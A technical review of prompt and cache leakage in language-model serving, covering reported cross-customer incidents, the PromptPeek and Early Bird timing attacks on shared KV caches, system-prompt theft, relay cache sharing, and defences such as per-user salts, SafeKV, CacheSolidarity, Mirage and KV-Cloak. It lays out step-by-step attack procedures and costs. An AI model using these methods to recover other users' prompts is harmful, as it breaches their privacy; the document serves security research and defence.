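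The reports from 2026 are less certain. On 5 June, some customers of Anthropic's API said they had received answers to other people's prompts. cside's *AI API security* (2026) collects these accounts and judges them consistent with a leak between customers, but notes that Anthropic had not confirmed one. cside, which sells website monitoring software, had only screenshots and users' accounts to go on. Anthropic's incident report, summarised in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, describes about three hours of increased errors and mentions no exposed data. The disruption makes a routing fault more plausible, but it could also have produced garbled answers that were not another customer's.

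In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) reports receiving what looked like a stranger's medical records during ordinary use of ChatGPT. The company that runs OpenAI's bug-reporting programme first closed the report as not reproducible, but an internal review later found a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, gave the report the highest priority and paid $2,000.

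Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the records were another user's real data, but later acknowledges that OpenAI did not confirm this, or even that the text contained personal information. A fault has therefore been confirmed, but not a leak. Uzonyi suggests two possible causes without choosing between them. ChatGPT's document search may have failed to restrict results to the user's own files, or a mix-up in the prompt cache may have attached another user's text to the request. In the second case, the model would have answered as if it had been given the other user's prompt, and a KV cache would have leaked content directly, without any timing measurements.

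### Telling a leak from invented text

A language model can write a convincing medical record for a patient who does not exist. The likely next tokens in a medical record or a software project include names, dates and file paths. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a chat model will write a plausible request and can go on to answer it. If a model drifts off its task in this way, its output looks like part of somebody else's conversation.

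Before computers wrote fluent text, a stranger's record on the screen was good evidence of a leak. Now a model may have invented the record, and invention may be far more common than leakage. If models drifted into unrelated text once in 10,000 answers (100 in a million), a rate chosen only for illustration, invented text would have outnumbered real leaks by about eleven to one even while Google's proxy was misdirecting Copilot's answers. Support staff who blame the model will usually be right, but they will sometimes dismiss a real leak.

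Two reports about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a leaked answer from a hallucination. In June 2026, a user was getting help with a web form when a tutorial for a different programming framework appeared in the middle of the answer. In the forum thread *Foreign code in agent response*, a Cursor employee called the text a hallucination and said the whole chat was logged under that user's account. The text was generic teaching material, which supports that reading. The log check is not decisive, because a misdirected answer might also be logged under the account that received it. Searching other customers' sessions for the same text would be a better test.

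The second report, canardleteer's *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, is harder to dismiss. In July, canardleteer was working on a Rust project on Linux when the agent tried to open files from a Chinese-language web project on a Mac. The file paths included a specific username and project name. Cursor's staff called this a hallucination too, at first without having seen the conversation.

The file names did not come from a web search, since the agent had run none, or from the user's computer, where the files did not exist. The agent may have invented them or received a reply meant for another user. The transcript does not show which, because the agent would have tried to open the files and failed in the same way in either case. The paths are some evidence of invention, since they referred to several unrelated projects and one was in Windows format, a mix unlikely to appear in a single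 stranger's Mac session.

canardleteer also asked the model, which argued that the details were oddly specific for pure invention. A model has no view of the provider's routing or of other customers' sessions, so its opinion adds nothing. Trying to reproduce the problem does not settle the matter either. The ChatGPT fault of 2023 depended on a cancellation at the wrong instant, and a user who repeated the same clicks would normally have seen nothing unusual.

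Unlike the person who receives the text, the provider can compare it with its own records, and Uzonyi recommends that it do so before closing any report that contains detailed personal data. canardleteer sent Cursor the conversation and request numbers, and a staff member opened a ticket. In the last message on the thread, canardleteer was still asking for the ticket number.

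## PromptPeek: reading another user's prompt from a shared KV cache

The PromptPeek attack recovers another user's prompt from a model server that is working correctly. Unlike in the ChatGPT fault of 2023, the server sends every reply to the customer who asked for it. The attacker learns the prompt from the order in which replies to their own requests arrive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues described the attack in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

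The PromptPeek researchers attacked SGLang, an open-source serving engine that, like vLLM, reuses KV-cache entries when two prompts begin with the same tokens. The attacker needs an ordinary account on the server the victim uses and the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Providers usually publish their tokenizers.

### How a match changes the order of replies

When requests queue up, SGLang first runs those that share the longest prefix with text already in the cache. This saves computation, but it also lets a request overtake others by matching just one more cached token.

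Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered the first three words. The next round goes as follows.

1. The attacker runs a language model of their own to list likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". The model also picks a very unlikely one, such as "%".
2. The attacker sends a batch of identical filler requests, "Imagine you are %". They keep the server busy, so later requests have to queue, and they put this text in the cache.
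3. The attacker sends the three guesses, followed by a second batch of fillers.
4. The server sorts the queue. The fillers match four cached tokens, and so does "Imagine you are an", because of the victim's prompt. The other two guesses match only three.
5. The replies to the first fillers arrive, then the reply to "an", then those to the second fillers, and finally those to "a" and "the".

If every guess is wrong, all three replies come after the fillers. Without the fillers, the attacker couldn't tell whether a reply came early because its guess matched or because its guess reached the server first. After a match, the attacker adds the token to the known text and starts the next round.

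The server deletes old cache entries when its memory fills up, so the attacker resends an earlier wrong guess to check whether the victim's prompt is still there. That guess entered the cache after the victim's prompt, so if the server has deleted the guess, it has almost certainly deleted the prompt too. The attacker then moves on to another prompt.

### The cost of guessing one step at a time

Because the server confirms each position separately, the attacker can guess the secret one position at a time. For a secret with 10 positions and 20 candidates for each, this takes at most $10\times 20=200$ guesses, while guessing the whole secret at once could take up to $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

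The number of candidates can also vary by position. For example, a health form might accept 2 genders, 80 ages, 150 weights and 40 heights. Guessing one answer at a time takes at most 272 attempts, whereas guessing all four together could take 960,000.

Wu and colleagues tested such a case with a prompt template that asked a model to calculate a person's body mass index and plan exercise and meals, and ended with fields for gender, age, weight and height. The attacker knew the template and recovered all four answers (male, 35, 90 kg, 5 feet 9 inches) with 60 requests. So few were enough because the attacker used a language model to pick likely values to try first.

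The real traffic would probably be much heavier, because Wu and colleagues count only guesses, not fillers. Their server ran up to 16 requests at a time, so each round needed more than 16 fillers before the guesses and more than 16 after them. At one guess per round, as in the tests behind those counts, 60 guesses would take at least 2,100 requests. Sending several guesses per round reduces the total, and a program can send all the requests without supervision.

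The search ends at the first token the attacker can't guess. If the list of candidates contains the right token with probability $p$ at each position, the attacker gets through $n$ positions with probability $p^n$. At $p=0.98$, the chance of recovering 50 tokens in a row is 36%. More than 90% of the tokens in the tests took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare ones took thousands. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

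### What PromptPeek recovered

The main tests used Llama2-13B on a single A100 processor with 80 GB of memory. The attacker used the same model to generate guesses. The ranges below cover three collections of prompts.

| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the text recovered | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87–100% | 64–93% | 126–212 |
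| The template | 96–100% | 98–99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the answer | 94–100% | 77–99% | 18–59 |

The paper's headline success rate of 95% for an attacker with no background knowledge includes partial recoveries. That attacker recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81%) in full, but only 56 of 180 (31%) from PromptBase, a commercial marketplace. The PromptBase prompts contained emojis, typing errors and odd formatting, which made the next token harder to predict. Many real users also write untidily, so 31% may be closer to what an attacker could expect from strangers' prompts.

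The attacker also cannot easily choose a victim, because the cache holds prompts from many users without their names, unless a prompt contains a name or an account number. Wu and colleagues ran all their tests on their own server. In a public cloud, the attacker's requests may go to a different machine from the victim's, where they cannot match the victim's cache entries.

### Early Bird: measuring the delay instead of the order

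PromptPeek depends on SGLang's rule for sorting the queue. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used time to first token instead, which doesn't require a particular queueing rule.

Caching one token shortens the delay only slightly. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, the PromptPeek paper estimates that the engine takes about 0.045 milliseconds to process a token and less than a hundredth of that to load its stored entry. Ordinary variations in the server's speed can easily hide the difference. The attacker therefore sends each guess together with a prompt that is sure to miss the cache, and compares the two delays.

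With one such comparison, the attacker recognised 88% of matches and mistook 10% of misses for matches. Repeating it ten times and accepting a guess only if more than five comparisons indicated a match raised the first figure to 99% and cut the second to 0.3%. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would have fallen even further:

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{10-j}\approx 0.00015$$

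The measured rate was about twenty times higher, probably because a disturbance on the server can spoil several comparisons in a row.

Song and colleagues used this method to steal system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give their chatbots. The attacker didn't have to wait for a victim, because sending the chatbot any message put its system prompt in the cache. The attacker could then send guesses directly to the engine behind the chatbot. Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses on average. Each guess took ten comparisons, or 20 requests, which gives the reported figure of about 111 requests per token. At March 2025 prices, those requests cost between $0.001 and $0.16 per recovered token, depending on the model.

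The search stopped at the first token it could not find within 80 guesses, so the reported recovery accuracy of 89% is not the share of each system prompt that the attacker obtained. Even in the more successful half of the 200 prompts, the search recovered only 11.58 tokens on average, about one short sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. The attacker's guessing model had also trained on other prompts from the same synthetic collection, an advantage that a real attacker might not have.

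Checking for a document that the attacker already has is much easier. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised users' files through DeepSeek's commercial API, with one developer account for all users. The attacker held 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which of them the victim had uploaded. The attacker counted every reply that came within two seconds as a match, and so found about 89% of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A match could reveal that a law firm is working on a particular merger, even though the attacker learns no new text. The same attack is possible on an API relay that serves many customers through one account.

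Some services also keep finished answers in a semantic cache and return one when a new question has a similar meaning, so the attacker doesn't need the exact words. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could detect that a victim had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. Five probes detected 95.4% of such questions but also falsely flagged 15.2% of questions about the same person with a different illness.

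### What the attack needs

To attack the prefix cache, an attacker must share it with the victim and know the exact text before the secret. The victim's entries must stay in the cache for the whole search, the signal must be distinguishable from the noise, and the attacker's guesses must be good.

Noise matters less if a correct guess lets the engine skip a long stretch of text. Yan and Zhang model the delay as $a+bL$, where $L$ is the number of tokens the engine must process, $b$ is the time per token and $a$ is a fixed overhead. If a correct guess lets the engine reuse $m$ more tokens than a wrong one, the reply comes about $b\times m$ sooner.

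Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this effect for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100.

| Shared prefix | First token without reuse | First token with reuse | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,447 tokens | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms | 65.4 ms |
| 2,119 tokens | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms | 116.8 ms |

The saving is about 0.05 milliseconds per token, close to Song and colleagues' estimate. An attacker checking for a long document sees the whole 117 milliseconds, but one extending a known prompt by a single token sees only 0.05, however long the prompt is. Long prefixes therefore mainly help an attacker confirm a long text, or guess a secret that comes before a long stretch of known text. If a template begins with the customer's name and continues with 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions, guessing the right name makes the reply much faster. A random user number at the start removes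 almost all of this speedup if the application adds it and users can't change it, because different users then share almost no prefix.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap in response time between cache hits and misses is wider for larger models and narrower on faster processors. Queueing delays on a busy server hide this gap. They affect PromptPeek less because it relies on the order of responses instead of their delay, but heavy traffic also fills the memory sooner. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the attacker recovered shorter pieces of text with more than 200 simulated users.

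An attacker who sends guesses slowly to avoid notice has the same problem. If the server deletes entries at random at an average rate $\lambda$, an entry survives for a time $T$ with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. An entry with an average life of five minutes has a 0.25% chance of lasting half an hour, unless the victim sends the prompt again.

### Why larger cache blocks are not enough

vLLM normally matches blocks of 16 tokens, so a single correct token has no visible effect. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, conclude that this makes guessing attacks computationally infeasible. For unknown free text they are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $10^{83}$ possible blocks.

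Addagada points out that many business prompts are fixed templates rather than free text. In a request for an account's transactions in a given month, the application supplies everything except the account number and the month. An eight-digit number has only $10^8$ possible values, and an attacker can check whether a particular account is in the cache with a single request. The attacker must know the rest of the block, so a number followed by the customer's own words is harder to check.

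Smaller blocks give only partial protection, even for free text. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, moving from single tokens to units of four reduced the share of recovered tokens from 91.5% to 49.0% and raised the average number of requests per token from 215 to 471.

### One cache per user, and vLLM's salt

Giving each user a separate cache closes the timing channel, but the engine must then process shared text again for each user. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that this delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the larger Llama-2-70B. In long conversations with DeepSeek-R1, the delay more than doubled. The slowdown depends on how much text users have in common, so it is small for private conversations and large for an application that puts the same long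 instructions before every question.

vLLM offers this separation through its cache salt, the extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Its developers added the option after the timing leak received a CVE number, CVE-2025-46570. It is off by default, so an operator who installs vLLM and changes nothing still shares the cache among all users. Computing a secret salt for each user takes little more than a microsecond per request, according to Addagada, so nearly all the cost comes from the lost sharing. An operator can reduce that cost by giving one salt to a group whose members trust each other, such as a company department.

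Addagada also proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, where the user's own text begins, so that everyone could share the common instructions. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching, but vLLM doesn't yet support it and Addagada hasn't measured it. It would also leave the common instructions open to the theft that Song and colleagues demonstrated, which is a problem only if the developer wants to keep them secret.

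Salts don't protect semantic caches, because a salt changes a question's hash but not its similarity to other questions. The provider has to keep a separate collection of answers for each user instead.

### SafeKV and CacheSolidarity: sharing only some entries

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to share harmless text and isolate the rest. Each new cache entry stays isolated until background checks find nothing private in it. SafeKV first searches for patterns such as email addresses, then checks the text with a small language model, and refers uncertain cases to the main model. A slow check postpones sharing but doesn't delay the user's answer.

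In more than 94% of the test periods, the attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text. The remaining risk comes mostly from text that the classifiers misjudge, such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without containing a name or number.

As a second safeguard, SafeKV monitors the number of different users per cache hit and makes an entry private again if the ratio looks suspicious. The paper gives a high ratio as the warning sign in one place and a low ratio in another. Either rule alone would miss some attackers, because an attacker with one account would produce a low ratio and an attacker with many accounts would produce a high one.

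CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry and doesn't analyze what the text means. Suppose Alice's prompt consists of a template followed by her medical details. When a second user's prompt matches the template, CacheSolidarity flags the last matching entry. From then on, other users can reuse the template but not the entries that Alice created after it. An attacker who guesses the medical details gets a cache miss every time, even when the guess is right.

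Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this protection. It doesn't cover a secret in the first block, where there is no earlier entry to flag. It also fails if the attacker is the first other user to match the template and guesses correctly at the first attempt. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35% had a secret in the first block, and the attacker guessed correctly at the first attempt between 1.5% and 5% of the time. The guesses came from BERT, an old and small language model, so a current model would probably do better. The flags are also part of the cache entries, so if the server deletes an entry and Alice sends the prompt again, the attacker may get another first attempt.

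Pennas and colleagues found that CacheSolidarity was faster than SafeKV and almost as protective, securing 96.1% of prompts compared with SafeKV's 97.0%. But SafeKV's code was not public, so they tested their own version. In most of the tests, its classifier ran on the same processor as the main model and took up memory that the cache could have used. When they gave the classifier a separate processor, SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity's speed.

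### Mirage: sharing the cache but hiding the hits

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, lets everyone use the whole cache but hides the hits when someone appears to be guessing. It counts the different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. In the normal setting, if a user tries a second new continuation in quick succession, Mirage holds back the whole reply until it seems as slow as a cache miss, while the processor works on other requests. It also shuffles replies to requests sent together, which removes the order that PromptPeek relies on. In tests on three models, Mirage reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing.

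The approach works because a timing attack on an unknown secret needs many guesses. If the secret contains $H$ bits of uncertainty and each reply reveals at most $C$ bits, a reliable attacker needs at least about $H/C$ requests. For a random eight-digit number and yes-or-no replies, the minimum is 27 requests, well above the single free guess that Mirage allows.

However, one free guess is enough for an attacker who only wants to know whether a particular account number or document is in the cache. CacheSolidarity has the same weakness when nobody else has used the template yet. A bank that must hide even which customers it has looked up therefore needs separate caches.

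| Defence | What users still share | What can still leak | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache or salt per user | Nothing | Nothing through prefix-cache timing | First token up to 38.9% later on Llama-2-70B |
| SafeKV | Text classified as harmless | Private text the classifiers miss | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to a flagged entry | Secrets in the first block, or a correct first guess | Up to 30% lower latency than separate caches |
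| Mirage | Everything | A correct first guess | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches |

The figures show what each defence saves compared with separate caches, but they can't be used to rank the last three because they come from different models and workloads.

### An intruder who can read the cache memory

None of these defences stops someone who can read the stored key and value vectors directly. Luo and colleagues consider the case where the attacker is the company that runs the servers. Some customers use confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a computation even from the owner of the machine. A KV cache can take up gigabytes, so fast systems often keep it outside the protected area without encryption. The company can then read the cache, and it usually has the model's weights as well.

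In the simplest case, the operator can calculate the prompt backwards. The first layer computes a token's value vector $v$ by multiplying its input vector $x$ by a known weight matrix $W$. If the matrix has an inverse, then

$$v=Wx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=W^{-1}v$$

and the operator can look up which token has the input vector $x$. This works on older models such as LLaMA-7B. Newer ones, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models, save memory by using shorter value vectors. Their matrices are not square and have no inverse, because many different inputs would give the same $v$.

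A second method avoids the inverse. The operator runs a copy of the model, computes the cache entry for each possible next token and picks the one closest to the stolen entry. This is the same stepwise search as in PromptPeek, but it runs on the operator's own machine, without network noise or anyone deleting the entries. The method also works on newer models and in every layer. In a third method, the operator loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the previous content.

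Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the vectors before they leave the protected area. Scrambling need not change the model's answers. In a simplified version, the engine multiplies every key $k$ by a secret invertible matrix $M$ and every query $q$ by the transpose of its inverse. The two changes cancel when attention compares them:

$$(M^{-\top}q)\cdot(Mk)=q^{\top}M^{-1}Mk=q\cdot k$$

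KV-Cloak also shuffles each block in a new random order, so an intruder can't work out the secret matrices by comparing many blocks. The engine's operators can build some of the matrices into the model's weights in advance to reduce the computation for each request. In the tests, all three attacks recovered only random noise. KV-Cloak increased the delay by less than 1% in most cases and had almost no effect on accuracy. It doesn't prevent timing attacks, since a request that matches a scrambled entry still gets a faster answer. It protects against the operator only if the secret matrices stay inside the protected area.

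## KeyPooling: how API relays undo providers' cache isolation

PromptPeek works only if the attacker and the victim share a cache, and customers of a commercial API cannot inspect the provider's machines to check whether they do. In 2024, several providers shared cached prompts among all their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep each organisation's cache separate, but a company that uses an API relay may still share a cache with the relay's other customers. The relay may send all their requests through one account, which the provider treats as a single customer.

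### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024 using ordinary accounts. They collected two sets of response times for each provider, one for likely cache hits and one for misses. For the hits, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an "attacker" account then sent one that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. For the misses, they sent fresh random letters. Nobody else would have sent the same text, so a hit could come only from the victim's request.

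The researchers collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

$$D=\max_t\big(F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies that arrived within time $t$. Without a shared cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution, so a large gap is unlikely. The researchers reported caching only where a gap as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Even the largest tests on chat models cost less than $9 each.

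They first used one account for both roles, then two users in the same organisation, then two unrelated customers. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared cached prompts between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this for its embedding model text-embedding-3-small, but shared cached prompts only within an organisation for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Anthropic also shared them only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

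The test also showed that each token in that model attends only to earlier ones, a design detail OpenAI had not published. Not all embedding models work this way, but prefix caching requires it, and the fast replies showed that OpenAI was caching prefixes.

The timing test could miss a provider's cache. DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits, but Gu and colleagues could not detect them from the timing. The reported hits confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

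The researchers informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their policy, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper appeared. The list of seven therefore describes providers as they were in 2024 and may not match what they do today.

Gu and colleagues could detect a long prompt they already knew, but they could not recover an unknown one because a single extra cached token did not reliably change the delay. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt put the attacker's own guess in the cache.

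### CacheProbe: one relay, one organisation

OpenRouter, a relay that reports 10 million users, gives customers access to models from many providers. It normally pays the providers itself and sends requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats those requests as coming from one organisation. Customers can instead enter their own provider key, which OpenRouter then uses to forward their requests.

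In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) adapted the 2024 test to compare these arrangements at three providers in November and December 2025. Fahey timed the replies and also read the count of cached input tokens that some providers include in each reply.

| Provider | Two direct accounts | Two OpenRouter accounts | Two OpenRouter accounts with their own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No reuse found | Reuse in every reply that gave a count | No reuse found |
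| Fireworks | No reuse found | Reuse, shown by timing | No reuse found |
| OpenAI | No reuse found | Reuse in 4.8% of requests | No reuse found |

The 4.8% for OpenAI is far below Fahey's threshold, which required hits in more than half of requests. It is still good evidence of sharing, because the prompts were random and a stranger could not have sent the same one by accident.

At Groq, the timing test alone would have missed the sharing. The reported count of cached tokens is a much clearer signal, and providers have a reason to publish it, since they charge less for them and customers want to check their bills.

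Fahey concluded that OpenRouter's shared credentials caused the reuse. This is plausible, but a customer who switches to a personal key may also get a different capacity pool, scheduler and route. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published KeyPooling, a method for changing these components one at a time.

### The four-request test

Alice and Bob have separate accounts at the same relay, which forwards their requests under one provider credential. The researchers control both accounts and test whether Bob can detect Alice's prompts. They write a new random prompt $P$, long enough for the provider to cache.

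1. Alice sends $P$.
2. Bob sends $P$.
3. Alice sends $P$ again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated new prompt, $P'$.

They note the number of cached input tokens that the provider reports for each request.

| Reported counts | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| [0, 1408, 1408, 0] | Bob's request used the entry that Alice's request created |
| [0, 0, 1408, 0] | The provider cached $P$, but Bob's request did not reach Alice's entry |
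| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Inconclusive, because nothing shows that the provider cached $P$ |

Alice's second request tests whether the provider cached the prompt at all, since Bob's count would be zero anyway if it hadn't. Bob's last request tests whether the count is high for every prompt, for example because the relay adds the same instructions to each one. On models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI rounds the reported count down to a multiple of 128, such as 1,408 (11 × 128).

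A single [0, 0, 1408, 0] result is weaker evidence of isolation than [0, 1408, 1408, 0] is of sharing, because a shared cache could also produce the first pattern. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines, so Bob's request might reach a different machine from Alice's first one and create a new entry for $P$ there. Alice's repeat might then hit Bob's entry. Getting the same result in repeated trials makes this explanation less likely.

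A relay can also keep a different kind of cache from the provider's, storing complete answers and returning them when the same request comes in again, as OpenRouter's *response caching* does. When Sun and colleagues tested relay software that they ran themselves, they recorded the outgoing traffic and confirmed that all four requests reached the provider.

### Five gateways and their defaults

Many relays run on open-source programs called gateways. Willison (2026) notes that resellers of pooled API keys mostly use One API and its successor NewAPI, both legitimate products. Sun and colleagues ran five gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API.

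By default, the five gateways choose a provider credential by model, group, provider or route, not by customer. Three of them choose again for every request, so if an operator buys more credentials to separate customers, each customer's prompts spread over time across all the credentials. All five gateways can tie a customer to one credential, but the operator has to set this up and also prevent the gateway from switching to another credential after an error.

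The researchers then put two customers on one credential. With OpenAI, all five gateways produced [0, 1408, 1408, 0]. With Anthropic, which caches a prompt only if the request asks for it, the gateways produced the same pattern, with counts between 1,066 and 1,074 in place of 1,408. Valid tests of Google Gemini's automatic cache found no reuse between customers, and four of the gateways rejected requests to create the kind of Gemini cache that customers set up explicitly.

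To identify the cause, Sun and colleagues ran 15 trials directly at one provider, which they do not name, and assigned the conditions at random. With the same credential and the same namespace (a label sent with the request), the second customer's request hit the first customer's entry in five trials out of five. With separate credentials it did so in none of five, and with separate namespaces also in none of five. If separation had no effect, a split as extreme as five against none would be rare:

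$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{2}{252}\approx 0.008$$

A relay can lose the customer's identity at any later step. In one version of Sub2API, the part that handles Grok models gave each customer a separate namespace and returned [0, 0, 184, 0], while the general OpenAI part returned [0, 185, 185, 0]. Relays can also buy access from other relays. When the second relay replaced the customer's identity with its own, the first relay's separation stopped working. Customers therefore can't tell whether their prompts are isolated from the name of the software or the relay alone.

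### What the OpenRouter tests found

Sun and colleagues chose the OpenRouter models before they knew any results, taking all closed chat models in the daily top 50 between 26 July and 1 August 2026. This gave 28 model labels, the names under which OpenRouter lists models. On 12 labels, at least one route let one account read cache entries that another had created. One label showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 were inconclusive, and the researchers did not run the final version of the test on the remaining four.

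The 12 labels accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the eligible models and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages measure how popular the models are, not how much traffic an attacker could probe. A label counts as positive if one route showed sharing once, and other requests for the same model may take different routes. The researchers also used only one pair of accounts, and requests from another pair might have gone through different credentials.

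Twelve of the 13 labels with a clear result showed sharing, but the proportion across all models could be very different because other labels were inconclusive. A label was inconclusive if the provider failed to cache the prompt or the requests took different routes, and those conditions could also make sharing rarer. The 80.5% of eligible volume that the researchers say their tests covered includes the inconclusive labels.

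On one route, the researchers also compared OpenRouter's credentials with customers' own keys. The second account hit the first account's cache entry in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five with customers' own keys. This rules out the explanation that the provider shared one cache among all its customers, as several providers did in 2024. Five trials alone would be weak evidence that using your own key is safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate extends to 52%. Fahey's tests are stronger evidence, since they found no sharing in 250 pairs of measurements at each of three providers.

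Sun and colleagues found the same sharing at five of six other relays, whose names they are withholding while disclosure continues. At two of the five, it appeared in only two of nine and one of eight valid tests respectively, so an attacker there would have to try several times. But the attacker loses little from a failed attempt, and a positive result is hard to explain except by sharing.

### Recognising a known prompt and recovering an unknown one

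Bob learns from a positive result that someone who shares his cache recently sent a prompt beginning with text he already has. If he has what looks like a competitor's leaked system prompt, he can learn that it is real and in use. The result doesn't identify the other customer, although a small relay may have only a few candidates.

Bob usually needs at least the first 1,024 tokens of the exact text. Coding agents make this easy because many begin each request with long, publicly known instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly. The customer's private text comes after these tokens.

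Recovering that private text requires PromptPeek's stepwise search, using the reported count instead of response times. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a high count may come from an earlier guess. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by also sending each guess after a different opening that the victim had never used. They then repeated the whole search without the victim's request.

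In the successful test, a victim account sent a known text of about 960 words followed by a secret of eight words, each taken from the same list of four. On a route to the model grok-4-fast-non-reasoning, the wrong guesses for the first word ("genius", "picnic" and "kitchen") each produced a count of 1,126, while the right guess, "bone", produced 1,127. In the repeat without the victim, all four guesses gave equal results. The program then found all eight words, building on each answer to find the next. A random guess at the whole secret would have had a one in $4^8=65{,}536$ chance of being right.

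The search used 128 requests, and the controls brought the total to 258, all within about 54 seconds. For a secret of $n$ words with $\alpha$ candidates for each, the full procedure takes

$$2+2n(3\alpha+4)$$

requests. Each position needs four checks and three requests per candidate, the whole search runs twice, and the victim sends two requests. With 2,048 candidates instead of four, an eight-word secret would take 98,370 requests. An attacker who skipped the second run would need about half as many, but would be less sure of the answer.

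This is still far from reading a stranger's messages. The researchers had planted the secret, knew the four candidates and had found a route that reported cache use in single-token steps. In two attempts with eight candidates per word, the right word stood out at all seven positions tested, but in each attempt one wrong guess missed the cache entirely and the program stopped, as designed. Of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one showed single-token steps throughout a calibration test, while two reported cache use in blocks of 128 tokens. Sun and colleagues found no commercial route on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

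Coarse reporting and larger cache blocks both make the search harder but not impossible. With reporting in steps of 128 tokens, an attacker can still detect a correct guess if known text after the secret extends the match past the next multiple of 128.

### More customers than separate caches

A relay could give each customer a separate provider account, but providers limit how many separate caches one company can have. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that on some platforms its caches are separate for each workspace, a division that an organisation can create for a team or project.

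| Access | Who shares a cache | Separate caches available to a relay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | One organisation, within a processing region | OpenAI creates additional organisations on request |
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | Up to 100 in an organisation |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | One organisation | One per organisation |
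| Claude through Google Cloud | One organisation, according to Anthropic | One per organisation |
| Resold consumer subscription | One account | One per account |

The companies describe caching for Claude on Google Cloud differently. According to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* documentation, each project has its own cache, which would let a relay add caches by creating more projects. An operator would have to test this before relying on it.

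If a relay has $N$ customers and can obtain only $D$ separate caches, some customers must share whenever $N>D$. Spreading the customers evenly keeps the number of sharing pairs as low as possible. The chance that two randomly chosen customers share a cache is then

$$\frac{N/D-1}{N-1}$$

If a relay split 10,000 customers evenly among 100 Anthropic workspaces, each workspace would have 100 customers, and two random customers would have about a 1% chance of sharing a cache. Each customer would still share a cache with 99 others, and an attacker could open several accounts to reach more of the workspaces.

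The argument depends on the providers' current limits and on the relay using its own credentials. If a relay required customers to supply their own keys, their caches would be separate and the problem would not arise. But the relay would lose much of its appeal, since customers use one partly to avoid opening an account with every provider. Gateways such as Sub2API, which can split consumer subscriptions among several users, are least able to separate those users, because the subscriptions have no workspaces.

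### A namespace after the public text

Sun and colleagues propose that the relay attach a namespace to each customer's requests and that the provider match cache entries only within it. The relay should compute the namespace itself:

$$n_d=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(d,m,v,\varphi)$$

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$. The relay computes it from the customer $d$ as identified at login, the model $m$, the provider $v$ and a policy version $\varphi$, then shortens the result to 128 bits. If customers could choose the value, Bob could copy Alice's. In a test with NewAPI and OpenAI, Bob's requests hit Alice's cache entries in all three trials when he forged her value. When the relay computed the value and overwrote his, his requests hit her entries in none of the three trials, while Alice's repeated requests still hit her own.

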